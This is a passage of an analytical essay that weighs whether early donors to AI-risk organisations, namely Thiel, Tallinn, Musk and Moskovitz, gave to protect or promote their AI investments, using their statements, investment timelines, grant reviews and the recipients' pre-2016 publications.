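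If Thiel kept a fifth of Founders Fund's gain on its first DeepMind shares, the connection earned him about $17.5 million, more than ten times the donations MIRI credits to his foundation.

But Thiel had been giving to MIRI for more than four years by then, and he couldn't have known who would come in 2010. Once he had seen that giving could bring him access, he had more reason to give for it. Yet MIRI soon became less useful for meeting founders, because it sold the conference and turned to mathematics. A year later, Thiel still offered up to $250,000 for its winter fundraiser. Someone who mainly wanted to hear about new companies would have done better to sponsor the conference under its new owner.

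Thiel probably didn't need MIRI to find start-ups, since plenty of founders wanted money from the first outside investor in Facebook. MIRI may have done more to persuade him that general AI was possible, at a time when most investors thought it was fantasy. Hagey says Yudkowsky had a profound influence on Thiel's early AI investments. If so, Thiel's gifts and investments may both have come from a belief that general AI was possible.

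In September 2007, three years before DeepMind existed, Thiel said in Reason's interview *'Technology Is at the Center'* that he gives to worthwhile causes for which there are "no market-based mechanisms". He meant work that would benefit everyone a little, 20 to 40 years later, which is too long for a company to wait. He called MIRI a great example.

This comes close to denying the industry reading, and Thiel said it before DeepMind existed, so he had no stake in it to protect. But Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) describes a talk at that conference in which he also considered how to profit from the Singularity, the point at which machines become smarter than people. He argued that the only sensible bet was on its going well, because someone who correctly predicted the end of the world still wouldn't make much money. An investor who thinks this way has a financial interest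 in AI safety, but he shares that interest with everyone else who owns technology stocks, and he would pay the whole cost of his own gift.

Thiel also wanted AI to arrive quickly. He told Reason that free countries should push the accelerator harder, and complained that bureaucratic regulation was in the way. At the 2009 conference he suggested that the greatest danger was that the Singularity would take too long, according to The New Atlantis, a journal that blogged from the event. He also said that government had no role in innovation. On a panel with Yudkowsky, the journal reports, he said it had been natural to get on board with the Singularity and "save the world".

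These statements are hard to reconcile with a plan for regulatory capture. Thiel opposed regulation before he had any known stake in an AI company and still opposed it while he funded MIRI. But he seems to have wanted people to build advanced AI soon and with some care, which was not Yudkowsky's view. That belief was compatible with Thiel's financial interests when he later invested in DeepMind.

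As the industry reading predicts, Thiel stopped giving to MIRI in 2015, the year after Founders Fund sold its DeepMind shares. But he had not left AI altogether, which weakens this evidence. Founders Fund had invested in Vicarious by then, and he pledged money to OpenAI that December.

Thiel gave a different explanation in a speech to the Oxford Union in January 2023. According to a transcript in the blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalled that the institute had once wanted faster progress, but said that by 2015 he felt it had shifted "from transhumanism to Luddite". He may not remember other people's views reliably. A forum post about the speech, *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, says he grossly misquoted one of Bostrom's papers.

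Thiel's account of MIRI is only partly right. Yudkowsky did at first want to speed up the Singularity, as Hagey says. But Open Philanthropy found that MIRI was writing in depth about how to give machines the right values as early as 2001, well before Thiel's first recorded gift. Thiel's explanation still fits what he said in 2007 and 2009. If he had always wanted the technology sooner, he would have had good reason to withdraw his support once MIRI wanted to delay it.

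By September 2025 Thiel was openly hostile. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes a lecture in which he said a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. Gizmodo suspects self-interest, because what Thiel considers evil is also what threatens his businesses. If so, at least one rich technology investor now thinks talk of extinction is bad for business, but that is weak evidence of what he hoped for from MIRI twenty years earlier.

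### Tallinn

The order of events matters especially for Tallinn, because he gave to AI-risk groups while he was a director of DeepMind. He was almost certainly worried about AI before he invested in DeepMind, although Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, says the investment first made him worry. Tallinn said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast in April 2026 that he had found Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype. He had written software to put them in chronological order. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* dates his first meeting with Yudkowsky to March 2009, when they talked for four hours at an airport restaurant.

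Those are later recollections, but Tallinn's matching offer to MIRI in December 2010, before he owned any DeepMind shares, supports them.

In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer them towards safety. This strategy works only if a company would have raised about the same amount without him. Otherwise his money helps it grow faster. He owned about 1% of DeepMind, so he can't have displaced much there, though his seat on the board gave him a chance to raise safety concerns directly. An investor who only wanted AI shares could also use this explanation to justify buying them.

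Tallinn concluded that "Plan A failed", and complained that people who were worried in private avoided acting on their concerns in public. If he had only wanted an excuse for owning his shares, he would have had little reason to announce that it no longer worked.

Tallinn has been just as ambivalent about Anthropic. He led its first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and Salon puts his contribution at $25 million, or about a fifth. He told Semafor that he liked the idea of a lab focused on safety but worried that another competitor would speed up the race. Kahn also calls him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and ended up putting no money in.

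Tallinn didn't join Anthropic's board. He said on Hsu's podcast that a seat would have created a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at FLI. But he wanted someone he trusted there, and he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who was working at Open Philanthropy. This is a strong example for critics who use the network test, because an investor wanted the former head of a charity he funded to help oversee an AI company. Staying off the board also left Tallinn freer to campaign for rules that the company might dislike.

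Tallinn has campaigned for several limits on AI development. FLI's letter of March 2023 asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Anthropic didn't sign it, and Tallinn told Semafor that he was disappointed. He also wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a new model. He called Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work.

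A limit on computing power would protect the leading companies less than an expensive licence would, because a leader couldn't use its money to stay ahead and smaller companies could catch up. A limit low enough to slow development would probably have cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money.

Tallinn has much more money at stake now than in 2013. Hsu suggested, based on an AI system's guess, that Tallinn's Anthropic shares were worth about $10 billion, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. Even if they were worth only $1 billion, a 10% rise would repay gifts of $100 million. Yet he told the podcast that he wanted AI development to slow down a lot. He also said that the war in Iran would probably disrupt the building of data centres in the Middle East, and called this great news from a safety point of view.

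Other parts of the interview support the critics. Tallinn praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its Mythos model and called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that companies won't regulate themselves. An investor might well notice restraint first in a company he partly owns. But Tallinn also said that he respected Hassabis and that he had played no direct part in the delay.

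Tallinn also gave an insider's version of the talent argument. He thought many heads of AI companies sincerely fear extinction, but that acknowledging the risk also gives them more legitimacy with their staff, and that leaders who dismiss it find it harder to hire. As evidence he pointed to the billions that Zuckerberg had paid for researchers, though Meta may have had to pay more for other reasons, such as being behind. Tallinn was talking about large labs in the 2020s, but acknowledging the risk could also have helped DeepMind recruit people who had read Yudkowsky.

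Tallinn also said that much of the technical work by safety researchers had helped people build more capable AI. If he is right, some of his own gifts may have benefited the industry even though he gave them to make it safer.

In at least one later case, Tallinn gave safety money directly to a company he partly owned. Kahn reports that he gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments, in 2018 and 2020. His investment firm held just under 9% of the company. The money was for research on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable. Tallinn thought this research might also make it safer to deploy a machine smarter than people.

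It would be reasonable to look closely at this gift under the stake test. Tallinn would have got his money back only if Faculty's value had risen by more than $8 million. An investor seeking a profit would normally have asked for more shares in return for $750,000. But the gift helped the company hire experts, and its other shareholders benefited without paying anything.

### Torres's charge that the donors financed the race

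Torres lists these investments in Salon and concludes that nobody has done more to speed up the race to general AI than the people who warn about it. Tallinn and Thiel backed DeepMind, Musk co-founded OpenAI, and Tallinn and Moskovitz helped pay for Anthropic. Torres also quotes Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, as Torres says, but Hagey's account supports his claim about DeepMind.

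The charge here is that people who believed the warnings about AI funded AI companies, which reverses the more common accusation that AI companies funded the warnings. Torres's argument doesn't depend on the donors being insincere. Torres suggests that many of them thought someone would eventually build general AI and preferred to do it themselves. So the charge could be entirely true even if no gift to MIRI was industry money.

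It also weakens the argument from dates, because a concern that helped create the labs wasn't separate from them, even if it came first. The donors may also have had an interest in believing that the right people should build AI, since that belief gave them a respectable reason to buy shares.

Torres goes too far in suggesting that without the "doomers" there probably wouldn't be an AI race at all. Google Brain began in 2011 without needing money from Thiel or Tallinn. In 2012, a University of Toronto team won a major image-recognition contest with a large neural network, and big technology companies began competing to hire neural-network researchers. DeepMind might have started later or stayed smaller without its early backers, but Google, Facebook and Baidu had commercial reasons to build AI labs.

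### Musk

Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he hadn't invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to make a return. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, quotes him as saying he liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on". By 2017 the press was reporting his explanation as fact, and Fortune (2017) wrote that worry drove him to invest in DeepMind.

He gave this explanation five months after Google had bought his shares, so it isn't a record of what he thought when he invested. It is plausible, because investors often learn things about a start-up that the public doesn't, and his stake was small compared with his holdings in Tesla. But someone who buys shares to watch a company can also hope to profit from them.

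In October 2014, three months before his gift to FLI, Musk went further and said he was increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, according to CSER, whose advisory board he had joined. A broad AI regulator could easily have hindered Tesla's work on driver assistance. But the proposal was vague and no government was about to adopt it, so making it did him little harm.

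The emails from 2015 to 2018 that emerged from Musk's dispute with OpenAI are more useful, because he wrote them to colleagues. In May 2015, Altman wrote to him that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth discussing. In February 2016, while urging his colleagues to pay top researchers more, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be very bad if the company won.

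These messages fit the personal reading, because Musk expressed much the same fear in private as in public. They also show that this fear could easily become a reason to build a competing lab.

The later emails show more interest in control. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and Musk wanted most of the shares and initial control. In February 2018 he forwarded and endorsed a proposal that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla with self-driving cars, and Tesla's earnings would pay for AI research.

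Here a donor was discussing how his own company could benefit, as the industry reading predicts. But the discussion was about a lab that built AI, and it came three years after his gift to FLI. The proposal also presented Tesla's money as a way to compete with Google, so it doesn't show that the fear was a pretence. Both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to release emails that helped their own case, so the released emails are a poor sample of what Musk was thinking.

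Musk's behaviour in 2023 looks worse. He incorporated an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March. About two weeks later he signed FLI's letter asking other labs to pause, and in July he announced xAI. A six-month pause by OpenAI would have given a new competitor time to catch up. Musk may still have believed what the letter said, but he had a clear conflict of interest when he signed it.

In August 2024 he publicly supported Senate Bill 1047, the Californian safety bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed. The bill would also have applied to his own company, xAI, if it trained large enough models. His support might therefore have gone against his own interests, even if, as a critic could say, he wanted to burden OpenAI.

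Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in April and May 2026. He accused its leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given money, but his claims failed because he had filed them too late. That result doesn't settle whether anyone misled him, let alone why he gave to OpenAI or FLI. The trial is useful mainly for its documents and testimony, though the main witnesses had a lot of money and reputation at stake.

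### Moskovitz

Moskovitz's motives are harder to infer from his grants, because Open Philanthropy staff chose the grants. In 2016 Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky recommended a first grant of $500,000 to MIRI, despite what Open Philanthropy calls "strong reservations". They had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

Before deciding, they asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within the next 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data.

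Two of the advisers were Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who worked at AI labs and helped found Anthropic five years later. So people from the industry helped judge MIRI, which warned about what the industry was building, and MIRI got a sixth of the larger sum. Open Philanthropy's staff also thought safety research would be most promising when done close to cutting-edge work on AI capabilities. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, 60 times MIRI's first grant. Its staff disclosed at the time that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

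These ties are reason enough to question Open Philanthropy's independence from the labs, but the advisers' main criticism has held up well. The strongest AI systems today come from deep learning, and MIRI's mathematics contributed little to them. Open Philanthropy's staff also wanted some researchers to focus on how standard approaches could fail, and valued MIRI partly because it was unusually pessimistic. A funder trying to protect AI companies would have had little reason to fund such work.

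Even if Moskovitz's foundation holds all of his Anthropic shares, as he says, the foundation itself has an interest in the company's success. It could reduce that conflict of interest by selling the shares, or by keeping decisions about AI grants separate from decisions about investments. The shares cannot explain the grants to FLI in 2015 and MIRI in 2016, because Anthropic did not exist yet.

### What the recipients published before 2016

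If the donors wanted to help their companies, the work they funded should show some sign of it. MIRI's work shows little. Open Philanthropy says that before 2013 MIRI mostly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and helped run the Singularity Summit, and that it then turned to mathematics.

Four of the five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. The fifth concerned how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself. DeepMind was training neural networks to play Atari games at the time, so an investor who wanted research that DeepMind could use would have funded something else.

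MIRI could have helped DeepMind more through attention and contacts, as it did in 2010. But Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI risk. That wouldn't have helped DeepMind's reputation with the people it wanted to hire.

One paper from FHI would have suited an AI company better. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in deciding who wins.

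A company in the lead could use that result to argue against new competitors. The paper appeared while Tallinn was on DeepMind's board, and Kahn lists him as a prominent donor to FHI but gives no dates. Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast that Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to make AI safer. The paper would seem to support that plan, but its model also implies that anyone in the race, including DeepMind, has a reason to neglect safety, which would make it poor publicity for the company.

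Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more people, and it didn't especially favor the owners of AI companies. Bostrom argued that anyone who developed superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity, and suggested that companies could promise in advance to share extremely large profits with everyone. Such a promise would cost shareholders little if general AI never arrived, but a great deal if DeepMind succeeded.

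Regulation was not a major demand in this work. In a survey that began as a MIRI report, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015) discussed review boards, surveillance and giving up the technology altogether, alongside many technical proposals. FLI's clearest request for a new law was a July 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which had little to do with keeping competitors out of the market for general AI. Yudkowsky did not call for shutting down large training runs until 2023.

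There is little sign that the recipients asked for laws to protect the donors' companies. They also seldom criticised those companies by name, but DeepMind and Vicarious were little known before 2014, so this is only weak evidence that the donors influenced the recipients.

### Four well-known donors

These four men aren't a representative sample of early donors. Critics usually choose them because they are famous and went on to own parts of AI companies, which makes it look as though donating early and owning part of an AI company always go together. Their choices also weren't independent, because they invested in some of the same companies and knew many of the same people. One friend's opinion could have influenced several of them.

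The donors' later behaviour is also weak evidence of what they wanted before 2016. Both their fortunes and the technology changed over ten or fifteen years, and any of them could have had different reasons for giving in 2011 and in 2023.

McCaleb, who has no documented holdings in AI companies from this period, gave MIRI more in 2013–14 than Thiel and Tallinn combined. This suggests a technology founder could make a large gift without having AI shares to protect, though he was only one donor.
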